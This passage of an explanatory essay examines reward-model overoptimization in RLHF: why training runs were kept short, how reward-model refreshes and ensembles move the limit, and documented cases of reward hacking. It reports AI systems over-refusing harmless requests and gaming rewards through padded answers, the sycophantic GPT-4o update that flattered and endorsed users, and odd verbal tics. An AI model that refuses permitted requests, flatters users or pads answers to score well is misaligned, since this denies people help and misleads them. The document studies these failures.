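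Another comparison suggests that the final assistant had not been optimized very hard. By the researchers' rough estimate, it did about as well as, or better than, best-of-64 sampling from a model not trained with reinforcement learning, whereas Gao and colleagues took best-of-n as far as 60,000 samples. The estimate is rough because the best-of-64 results came from an earlier stage of the project with different data.

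The clearest sign of a limit at Anthropic also comes from an earlier stage. Many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. The policies' harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few training examples, while their helpfulness scores were still well inside the range.

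So a single run can pass the limit for one goal before reaching it for another. Anthropic mainly addressed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which let training continue.

Reward-model error may not be the whole cause of those responses. Anthropic collected the harmlessness data by asking raters to pick the more harmful of two replies. The data therefore showed the reward model what to avoid but contained few thoughtful responses to harmful requests, so a flat refusal was an easy way to score well. Lambert makes a related point about Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, which became notorious for refusing to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. He attributes such refusals to the developers' data guidelines and the balance they wanted between safety and usefulness, and considers it inaccurate to blame RLHF as a method.

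### DeepSeek's limit on preference rewards

DeepSeek used both kinds of reward on models built from the same base, which makes its work the closest comparison available within one company. It trained R1-Zero on math, programming and logic problems, with rewards set by rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, which came to more than five million answers over 10,400 steps.

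Over its long training run, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a math competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Performance jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. A run as short as InstructGPT's would have ended before most of this improvement.

The last of R1's several training stages was a round of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful while improving its reasoning. It lasted 1,700 steps, and verifiers supplied the rewards for reasoning problems. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that general prompts and preference rewards were used only in the last 400 steps, because DeepSeek had found that using those rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking. The verifier-only run was 26 times as long as those 400 steps.

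That ratio exaggerates the difference between the two rewards. R1-Zero started as a raw language model with much to learn about solving problems. R1 had already trained on about 800,000 worked examples and other responses before its training with preference rewards began, so it had less left to gain. The comparison within the last stage is fairer, since that stage used verifiers throughout and preference rewards for less than a quarter of its length.

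DeepSeek probably didn't stop at 400 steps for lack of compute. It used about 101,000 GPU hours on R1-Zero and 41,000 on R1, so it could have run a longer final stage if it had expected one to help.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains the late use of preference rewards differently. It says new reasoning skills are fragile and preference rewards become feasible only after earlier stages have consolidated those skills. This could explain why DeepSeek saved these rewards for the final stage, but not why it used them for only part of that stage. DeepSeek's own explanation is about the number of steps.

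The evidence for hacking is a chart from a training run with the helpfulness reward model. The reward rises while the trained model's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, declines. DeepSeek thinks the reward model had systematic biases, and the trained model learned to write answers that the reward model rated highly but people would not.

The chart fits that interpretation but does not establish it, because the reward measures the helpfulness of general answers and Codeforces measures programming. To show overoptimization in the strict sense, DeepSeek would have had to show that people liked the general answers less as their reward rose. A policy could also lose programming skill because training on chat changes the same network, even if the chat answers were improving. DeepSeek had a good reason to stop in either case, but only overoptimization would be a failure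 of the reward model.

The preferences also came from a model rather than directly from people. To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of answers four times, with the order of the answers randomised, then averaged the judgements and dropped pairs without a clear winner. This left 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar across the dataset, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. The problem appeared anyway, so a simple preference for length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Because no human raters judged the pairs, the episode is evidence about learned reward models in general, but we can infer little from it about how human raters would have done.

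Among the developers of the published runs, only DeepSeek deliberately cut preference training short to avoid reward hacking. It also used no neural reward models on reasoning tasks, because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek could stop in time because it was tracking a measure that got worse. OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said. Some expert testers had thought the model felt off, but Lambert recounts that the update looked good on offline benchmarks and that users in trials preferred it. OpenAI withdrew it three days after release. Overoptimization shortens a run only if developers notice it, and the early-stopping explanation for mild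 hacking assumes that they usually do.

### Other reasons to stop

Human labels are expensive, but that limits a run only indirectly. Once a reward model exists, a policy can train against it for as long as the developer likes without another human judgement. However, the expense limits how good the reward model is, so overoptimization sets in sooner. It also limits how often the developer can check progress with people, and a developer who cannot afford enough checks to find where quality peaks may sensibly stop well before that point.

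Frequent updates to the reward model gave Anthropic another reason not to prolong any one run. Roughly every week, the company retrained its reward models on fresh comparisons and trained a new policy instead of continuing with the old one. There was little point in optimizing further against a reward model that a better one would soon replace.

Reinforcement learning was also difficult to run. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce OpenAI's early summarization work with openly available models. They write that outsiders had struggled to reproduce OpenAI's RLHF because small details of the code can determine whether training is stable, and because the models take a long time to train. PPO usually needs three or four models in memory at once, and the policy has to generate new answers throughout training. Huang and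 colleagues list more than 20 details that matter. One is switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because dropout makes the KL penalty unreliable and disrupts PPO's updates.

Instability ended some of Anthropic's runs, which makes it the best-documented rival explanation for the short runs. But it isn't fully separate from reward-model error. The small policies were the hardest to stabilize, and Bai and colleagues thought this was probably because almost all of the comparisons involved answers from 52-billion-parameter models. The small models wrote answers unlike those the reward models were trained on, so this instability may be another result of using a reward model to score unfamiliar text.

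RLHF also makes a model's answers more alike. This risked leaving Anthropic with fewer useful comparisons, since a choice between two nearly identical replies shows little about what raters prefer. The researchers therefore gave raters several versions of the assistant at once, taken from different points in training and different rounds of refreshing. They do not mention shortening runs for this reason.

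Developers may also have stopped because the gains had levelled off. Ouyang and colleagues used this reasoning for two comparison models trained on standard language datasets without reinforcement learning. For one, the reward model's score stopped improving after about 400,000 examples, and they judged that more training was unlikely to help. They don't make this argument for InstructGPT, but it would have been natural to, since a run that gets halfway to the peak already has most of the available gain.

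A plateau in quality is hard to distinguish from the overoptimization limit, because a reward model's errors flatten the quality curve before they turn it downwards. If the training reward has levelled off too, the policy may have learned all it can from that reward. If the reward is still rising while human ratings stay flat, the policy is finding answers that score higher but that people don't rate as better. A developer needs human ratings from several points in the run to tell these cases apart, and of these papers only Anthropic's describes collecting them.

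A loss of skill on standard benchmarks is a more plausible reason for keeping RLHF runs short, and OpenAI did see this happen. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 57.7 on SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test, after supervised fine-tuning and 43.7 after RLHF. Its score for translating French into English fell from 36.9 to 24.2.

OpenAI's remedy was to mix ordinary text into RLHF, which brought the reading score back up to 59.9 and the translation score to 34.3. The researchers had also tried to keep a 1.3-billion-parameter policy closer to the original GPT-3 model by raising the weight of the KL penalty to 2, a hundred times its normal value. This didn't remove the losses, and the reward fell sharply. If a stronger penalty works like stopping early, as Gao and colleagues found, a shorter run would probably not have prevented the losses either. So once OpenAI had the text mixture, it had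 little reason to keep training short to avoid benchmark losses.

Other developers got different results. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered benchmark scores for small models but maintained or raised scores for models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Lambert cites a 2023 report on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, in which DPO improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores. He also cites Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 whose DPO stage improved math and coding as well as chat. The drop in benchmark scores seems to depend on the model and the training data, so it can't have forced every developer to stop early.

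Overoptimization does sometimes determine which version of a model a developer releases. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, chose a version that was better at math, coding and reasoning over versions that scored highest on chat benchmarks judged by language models. Lambert notes that these chat scores are easy to inflate, so the developers may have been avoiding overoptimization. They may also just have cared more about math and code, in which case they would have made the same choice with a perfect reward model for chat.

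## How far fresh labels and sturdier reward models move the limit

A developer whose reward model has become unreliable can update it with new comparisons of the latest policy's answers and then resume training. Developers can also build a reward model that withstands more optimization from the start. The more extra training these methods allow, the more they could have weakened any protection the overoptimization limit gave against reward hacking.

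### Why new comparisons help

A reward model's first comparisons come from an early policy, whose answers mostly earn low scores. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of RLHF, gives this as the reason reward models can stop matching human preferences at high scores. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy into this range.

If a reward model overrates long answers, for example, raters giving fresh labels compare the policy's overlong answers with shorter ones. When they prefer the shorter answers, the retrained reward model can learn where extra length stops helping.

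Bai and colleagues found that raters preferred Anthropic's refreshed assistants to assistants trained only on the original comparisons. But the refreshed assistants also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To rule out these explanations, the researchers trained two more policies with identical settings, on helpfulness alone. The first policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 original comparisons. The second's learned from the same number, split evenly among original comparisons, comparisons of answers picked by best-of-n, and comparisons of answers from RLHF policies. Raters clearly preferred the second policy.

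Both reward models had the same amount of data, so the improvement came from which answers the raters had compared. The experiment can't separate the effect of the RLHF policies' answers from that of the best-of-n answers. It also measured how good the policies were, but not how much further training could go before quality peaked.

### Refreshes at Anthropic and Meta

In its weekly refreshes, Anthropic trained each new reward model on the old and new comparisons together. Meta did something similar for its Llama 2 chat models. According to Meta's report, *Llama 2* (2023), raters delivered comparisons in weekly batches, about 1.4 million in all. Meta found that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on answers from a newer policy, so before each round of tuning it collected comparisons on the latest policy's answers.

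Meta trained five versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. It fine-tuned the early ones on answers picked by best-of-n, and later ran PPO on top of this. PPO ran for 200 to 400 steps of 512 answers each, or roughly 100,000 to 205,000 answers, which is shorter than InstructGPT's run. Meta decided when to stop by evaluating the model on held-out prompts, but didn't report whether those evaluations detected overoptimization.

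To check for overoptimization across versions, Meta scored its models with a second reward model trained on a broad mix of public comparisons. The two reward models' scores had not diverged, and Meta suggested that the refreshes might be the reason. This is weak evidence that the refreshes prevented overoptimization, because Meta didn't compare against a series of models trained without them, and two reward models can share a flaw.

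Other judges favoured Llama 2 over ChatGPT by less than Meta's own reward models did. GPT-4 still preferred the latest version more than 60% of the time. Human raters, using a different set of prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% a tie, which leaves ChatGPT ahead in about 32.5%.

Refreshing also made the third version of Meta's model worse at writing rhyming poems. Up to that version, Meta had trained each model only on answers from the one before. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem.

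Few groups can afford weekly human labels. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) write in *RLHF Workflow*, a guide to iterated training, that fresh human feedback is usually infeasible for open-source developers with limited resources. They instead train a preference model on public datasets and use it to label each new round of answers. These labels can keep a policy improving, but they also carry over the preference model's errors.

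### What refreshes could achieve at best

Gao and colleagues did not run repeated refreshes, but they derived a formula for them from their law for reinforcement learning. They split a run that covers a total distance *d* (the square root of the KL divergence) into *k* rounds, each with a fresh reward model. Each round covers a distance of *d*/*k* and adds a gold reward of (*d*/*k*)(*a* − *b* log(*d*/*k*)). Adding up the *k* rounds gives

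$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

At the same total distance, refreshing adds *bd* log *k* to the gold reward. It also moves the peak. The slope of the new curve is *a* − *b* log *d* + *b* log *k* − *b*, and setting this to zero gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = k\,e^{\,a/b-1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\,d_{\text{peak}}$$

The peak is *k* times as far out and *k* times as high as in a single run. Because KL is the square of the distance, KL at the peak is *k*² times as large. The peaks below use the earlier illustrative values, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2.

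| Rounds | *d* at the peak | KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 55 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 218 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 29.6 | 874 | 5.9 |

A gold reward of 5.9 would put the average answer 5.9 standard deviations above the starting average. If the starting scores are normally distributed, the original policy would write an answer that good about once in 500 million attempts. These numbers are only an example, but they show that gains can't keep growing in proportion to the number of refreshes for long.

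The formula assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round, which requires each new reward model to be as reliable on the improved policy's answers as the first one was on the original answers. Anthropic's data suggest that this becomes harder. The final reward model picked the preferred answer 74% of the time on the original comparisons, 70% on answers from best-of-n and 67% on answers from refreshed policies. Meta's helpfulness reward model was also less accurate when answers were close in quality. It was right 80.7% of the time when raters considered one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw almost no difference. As a policy improves and its answers become more alike, the reward model probably learns less from each comparison.

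The formula also assumes that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues based this assumption on how KL grew within a single run. But if one round teaches the policy to pad its answers and the next teaches it to stop, the second round partly undoes the movement of the first. Anthropic trained a new policy after each refresh, so distance did not accumulate across its rounds. Each refresh helped by giving the next run a better reward model.

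Even under these assumptions, the formula can't hold for every number of rounds. At a fixed total distance, the gain it predicts grows without limit as *k* rises, because the underlying law has an infinite slope at the start. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down once the rounds became short enough, and left finding that point to later research.

### Four rounds of simulated refreshes

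Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated refreshes. They used AlpacaFarm, a dataset and simulator for studying RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of the raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model picked the better answer to each. The researchers then trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

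They varied what a round inherits from the rounds before it.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything so far | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward model | Newest only; the average of all scores; the lowest score; one model with averaged weights | With small reward models, averaging scores or weights did not beat the newest model |
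| Starting policy | The latest policy; a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point; the original fine-tuned model | Restarting from the original was most robust |

With a single round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. When the researchers restarted the policy each round, gold reward was still positive at high KL after four rounds, however they combined the comparisons. Even a reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first one, which was also trained on 1,000. Newer comparisons therefore helped even without a larger dataset, which agrees with Anthropic's controlled experiment.

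Keeping all the comparisons helped further, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, this gave the reward model four times as much data. Part of the improvement may come from how little data the study started with, since Gao and colleagues' proxies barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A developer starting with a well-trained reward model might gain less.

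The gains shrank with each round and were small after three rounds for most methods. A little overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every configuration, and some of it didn't show in the average scores. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the mismatch grew again at high KL in every round, though fastest in the first.

These results don't support the formula's equal gain from every round. The version that continued from the latest policy, which most closely matches the formula's assumptions, overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Prolonged training had also made its answers less varied, which left less for later rounds to improve. Blending the latest policy with its own starting point allowed steady progress but did not catch up with restarting from the original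 model.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the formula, because every round lasted 6,000 steps even if quality had already peaked. Continuing from a policy stopped at its peak might work better, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart. But restarting also has a drawback, because each policy must make all its progress in a single run. On this evidence, refreshing a reward model lets a run go further, but falls well short of multiplying the limit by the number of rounds.

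### How much a larger set of labels helps

Refreshing changes which answers raters compare and usually increases the number of comparisons too. Aouad and colleagues isolate the effect of the number. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction *p* of all answers would suit any given prompt, so *p* is a rough measure of how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats, no policy can improve on the starting average by more than

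$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound combines a limit from the budget with a limit from the number of comparisons. The best of *N* draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log *N*) above average when *N* is large, and a budget of *K* nats allows roughly a choice among *e*^*K* answers, so the first limit is σ√(2*K*). But *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt. The policy has no information about other answers, so choosing among them gains nothing on average. Once *K* exceeds log(1 + 2*pM*), a larger budget does not raise the bound.

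Suppose *p* is 0.01, a value chosen for illustration.

| Comparisons | Usable budget (nats) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 4.7σ |

Going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons adds about 2.3 nats of usable budget and raises the bound by about 12%. Every tenfold increase in data adds about log 10 nats, provided 2*pM* is large, but each one raises the bound by a smaller percentage than the last.

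Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen dataset can come close to this bound. They take about √(2*M*) answers and have a rater compare every pair, which gives a full ranking of the answers. With 300,000 comparisons, this method can rank about 775 answers. In the limit of large budgets and datasets, the guaranteed gain is within a factor of √2 of the maximum.

To test the predicted dependence on data, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, with 300 pairs per prompt. They increased the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, used each proxy to select among them, and recorded the highest average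 gold reward across all amounts of selection.

The peak gold reward rose almost in a straight line with √(log *M*). The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels, and about 95% to 96% when about a third of the labels were randomly reversed. Growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* fitted much worse. Growth in proportion to log *M* was harder to rule out, because for the smallest proxy it fitted about equally well, and slightly better with noisy labels. The experiments therefore strongly support slow growth with diminishing returns, but are less decisive between √(log *M*) and log *M*. They also don't test the size of the bound, because each fitted line had its own intercept and slope.

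These experiments used best-of-n and "tilting" instead of training a policy with PPO. Tilting reweights the sampled answers so that their probabilities rise exponentially with the proxy score. It approximates the ideal solution to the RLHF objective with a KL penalty, but it can only choose among answers the starting model already wrote. The usable budget is therefore no guide to when a PPO run should stop. PPO uses far more KL for the same progress, and Anthropic's runs typically went well beyond nine nats.

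The theory also assumes that developers choose which pairs to label without knowing their quality. A refresh breaks this assumption because it collects labels on answers that earlier training has improved. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work. Their model may understate the value of adaptive collection, since it treats each answer's quality as independent of the others. In real text, good answers resemble one another, and a policy that has learned to write them gives raters better answers to compare. This would help explain why Anthropic got a better assistant from the same number of labels.

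### Averaging reward models

Several reward models trained on the same comparisons will differ in some of their mistakes. An ensemble combines them so that a policy can't score well by exploiting a flaw in only one. The simplest version averages their scores. Liu and colleagues explain that this makes the policy less sensitive to any single model's peculiarities. More cautious versions use the lowest score or subtract a penalty when the models disagree.

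Suppose three reward models give a padded answer scores of 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5, and a concise one 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8. The padded answer wins on average, by 1.1 to 0.9. If only the lowest score counts, the concise answer wins by 0.8 to −0.5. But if all three models had scored the padded answer at 2.0, no way of combining their scores would have revealed that it was overrated.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) discusses two 2024 studies of reward model ensembles. *Reward model ensembles help mitigate overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, showed that ensembles reduce reward hacking in experiments with a gold reward model. *Helping or herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that policies still exploit a misleading feature when every reward model in the ensemble favours it.

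Wolf and colleagues built their ensembles from the reward models of successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores did no better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, both averaging and taking the lowest score did nearly as well as keeping all the comparisons. An ensemble must run several reward models on every answer, so it adds to the computing resources RLHF needs, and RLHF already keeps three or four models in memory.

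### How a KL penalty can fail

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa and colleagues argue that keeping the policy close to its starting point can fail to compensate for a flawed reward model if the reward model's errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger.

For example, suppose the chance that an answer from the starting model scores above *t* is 1/*t*². Scores above 10,000 occur once in 100 million answers, purely through reward-model error. A policy that writes such an answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before gains at least 100 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.01 × log(1,000,000) − 0.01, or 0.13 nats. If it instead writes an answer that scores above 100 million once in 10,000 times, the average gain is at least 10,000 points and the divergence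 falls below 0.003 nats.

As this process continues, the average reward can rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, so neither a fixed KL penalty nor a fixed KL budget rules it out. Real quality hardly changes, because almost all the answers are the same as before. With normally distributed scores, by contrast, a divergence of 0.13 nats can raise the average reward by at most about half a standard deviation.

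Published training curves show no sign of such extreme errors. Gao et al. and Bai et al. both found that the proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL, as it would with normally distributed scores. But this does not rule out heavy tails, because reinforcement learning reinforces only the answers the policy writes, and a run with a few hundred thousand samples would probably never produce a one-in-100-million answer. A refresh would probably miss it for the same reason. The heavy-tail argument is therefore more a reason to worry about much stronger optimization than an explanation of why RLHF runs were short.

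### Two methods from 2026

Some recent methods try to keep a reward model useful for longer without collecting new labels. Ono and colleagues start by observing that many training algorithms compare each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. A small reward-model error can therefore push the policy in the wrong direction if it raises a bad answer's score from just below the average to just above it.

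Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily this could happen for each answer. It uses the reward model's last layer, which turns a list of internal features into a score. If *A* is an answer's lead over the average score and *h* its features, the smallest change in the layer's weights that could erase the lead is

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h\rVert}$$

where *h̄* is the average of the features for that prompt. The method multiplies the answer's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two answers each lead by 0.5 points, but one lies at a distance of 1 from the average features and the other at a distance of 5. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε at 0.05, the typical answer keeps 90% of its effect and the unusual one 50%.

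Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarization and AlpacaFarm instructions with two families of language models. In most settings, its answers had the highest win rate under a gold reward model, ahead of an ensemble and three other methods. The method needs only one reward model and no access to that model's training data. However, it accounts only for errors in the last layer. If the earlier layers have learned to treat padding as a sign of quality, the method may still rate a padded answer as safe to reinforce.

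*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model during training. R2M lets the reward model read the policy's internal states, which change as the policy learns. After each training step, it adjusts only the reward model's scoring layer and the part that reads those states. Compared with the same training algorithm without R2M, it raised the win rate by 5.2% to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and by 6.3% on Reddit summaries.

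R2M resembles a refresh, but no one labels the new answers. For each prompt, it treats the answer that the reward model scored highest as preferred to the one scored lowest. This may help the reward model keep up with a changing policy, but if the model already overrates padded answers, the new training pairs will repeat the mistake because they come from its own scores.

Both methods improved the quality of the answers, but those gains do not establish how much further either method moves the point where quality peaks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that developers need to both improve the reward and limit optimization, because weaker optimization does not repair an unreliable reward and a better reward can still fail under very strong optimization.

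### Errors that fresh labels repeat

A refresh corrects the reward model only where raters disagree with it. Collecting more comparisons tends to average out raters' random mistakes, which is why Aouad and colleagues still found improvement with a third of the labels reversed, but it doesn't remove mistakes that raters share. In the savings example, a rater who still doesn't do the sum would choose the wrong answer again, and might do so more readily if the policy had learned to present it better.

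Wolf et al. and Aouad et al., like Gao et al., treat the gold model's judgement as the truth, so their simulations can't measure this problem.

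## What reward hacking under RLHF looked like

Unlike simulations with a gold model, real training runs can reveal rater error as well as reward-model error. Showing people the answers helps tell the two apart, because people will reject an answer that only the reward model overrates.

Researchers and developers have described three hacks in enough detail to try this: padding answers, flattering users and, in ChatGPT's case, mentioning goblins.

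### Long answers

Researchers noticed early that RLHF makes answers longer, but they mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of RLHF's apparent improvement came from length. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. The first, WebGPT, contains about 19,600 comparisons in which human raters chose between answers to open-ended questions. The second, from Stack Exchange, treats the answer with more upvotes as preferred. In the third, RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, one prompted to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful.

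On WebGPT, training raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. The researchers sorted the answers from before and after training by length into 20-token bins and compared the rewards within each bin. Rewards would rise within the bins if the policy learned to write better answers of a given length. Such rises made up only 2% of the total gain in reward, and the rest came from writing longer answers.

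They then ran PPO again with a simple formula in place of the reward model:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here *L* is a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. A 156-token answer gets a reward of 1 and a 78-token answer gets 0.5, regardless of content.

| Preferences | Longer answer preferred | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length reward |
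|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rate is the share of 500 test prompts on which judges chose the trained policy's answer over the starting policy's. With so few prompts, a gap of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may themselves favour long answers.

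But the judges didn't always prefer longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting WebGPT policy and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The policy trained on the length reward won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive padding would take a policy far from its starting point, so the penalty may have pushed it to add description instead. Without the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

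A reward that ignored content taught the policy to write answers the judges liked. The reward model, trained on thousands of human choices, did about as well while making the answers almost twice as long.

The raters slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model exaggerated that preference. Across eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues tracked how the model scored each training pair as it trained, and found that for most pairs it never scored one answer clearly above the other. In the rest, the longer answer usually scored higher. Most of the model's confident mistakes were on pairs where the raters had chosen the shorter answer.

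Changes to PPO, such as tripling the weight of the KL penalty or leaving long answers out of training, often made answers shorter than ordinary PPO did, but still longer than before training. Rebalancing the preference data, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, worked well on Stack Exchange. The policy's answers became shorter than the starting policy's, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, rebalancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so that reward model seems to have relied mostly on length.

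*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people prefer padded answers, which Singhal and colleagues had not done. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer while changing nothing else, then rewrote the results to make them shorter, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs. The majority chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, leaving out ties and split votes, while four reward models gave it the higher score 60.1% of the time on average.

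So padding mainly exploits reward-model error. Raters choose longer answers slightly more often in ordinary comparisons, perhaps because longer answers usually contain more information, but they choose them less often when the extra length adds nothing. This is an example of causal Goodhart. But the raters in this experiment had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them more careful than the raters who labelled WebGPT.

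The gap was similar for jargon, which the reward models favoured in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%. But people liked answers formatted as lists as much as the reward models did. If a developer wants prose, the preference for lists is an error by the raters.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested flattery by rewriting answers to agree moderately more with the user. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models favoured it slightly less often than people did. But the reward models were poor at predicting when people would prefer it. They disagreed with the majority on about 40% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

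In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' approval a larger role in training an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, by adding a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI combines several rewards, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

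Users hadn't rated the new answers that the policy wrote during training, so OpenAI probably used a model that predicted users' reactions from past ones. OpenAI doesn't describe how this reward worked.

The update looked good on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which did not track flattery. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

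The testers who thought the model felt off included the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this team found the model too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, the usual term for this kind of flattery. In OpenAI's milder account, testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, the company released the update because of the good results with users.

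The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

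Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators instead of giving better answers. That fits this case, because real users preferred the update in the A/B test. They would not have preferred a policy that had only found flaws in a reward model. The main cause was therefore error by the raters, who in this case were ordinary users.

Reward-model error may have added to the flattery. The complaints suggest that the flattery went beyond what many people wanted, and a reward model that learned from milder flattery could have scored the extreme kind too highly. But people may enjoy praise in one answer and tire of it over several days. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports this second explanation. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not paid enough attention to how people's use of ChatGPT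 changes over time. More thumbs-up ratings would not have corrected this problem, because each one records what someone thinks of a single answer.

### Goblins and other verbal habits

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much sillier case. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, but with GPT-5.4 both employees and users noticed many more mentions of such creatures.

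Most mentions of "goblin" came from one setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Per response, it used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to examine answers generated during reinforcement learning, comparing those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers with either word.

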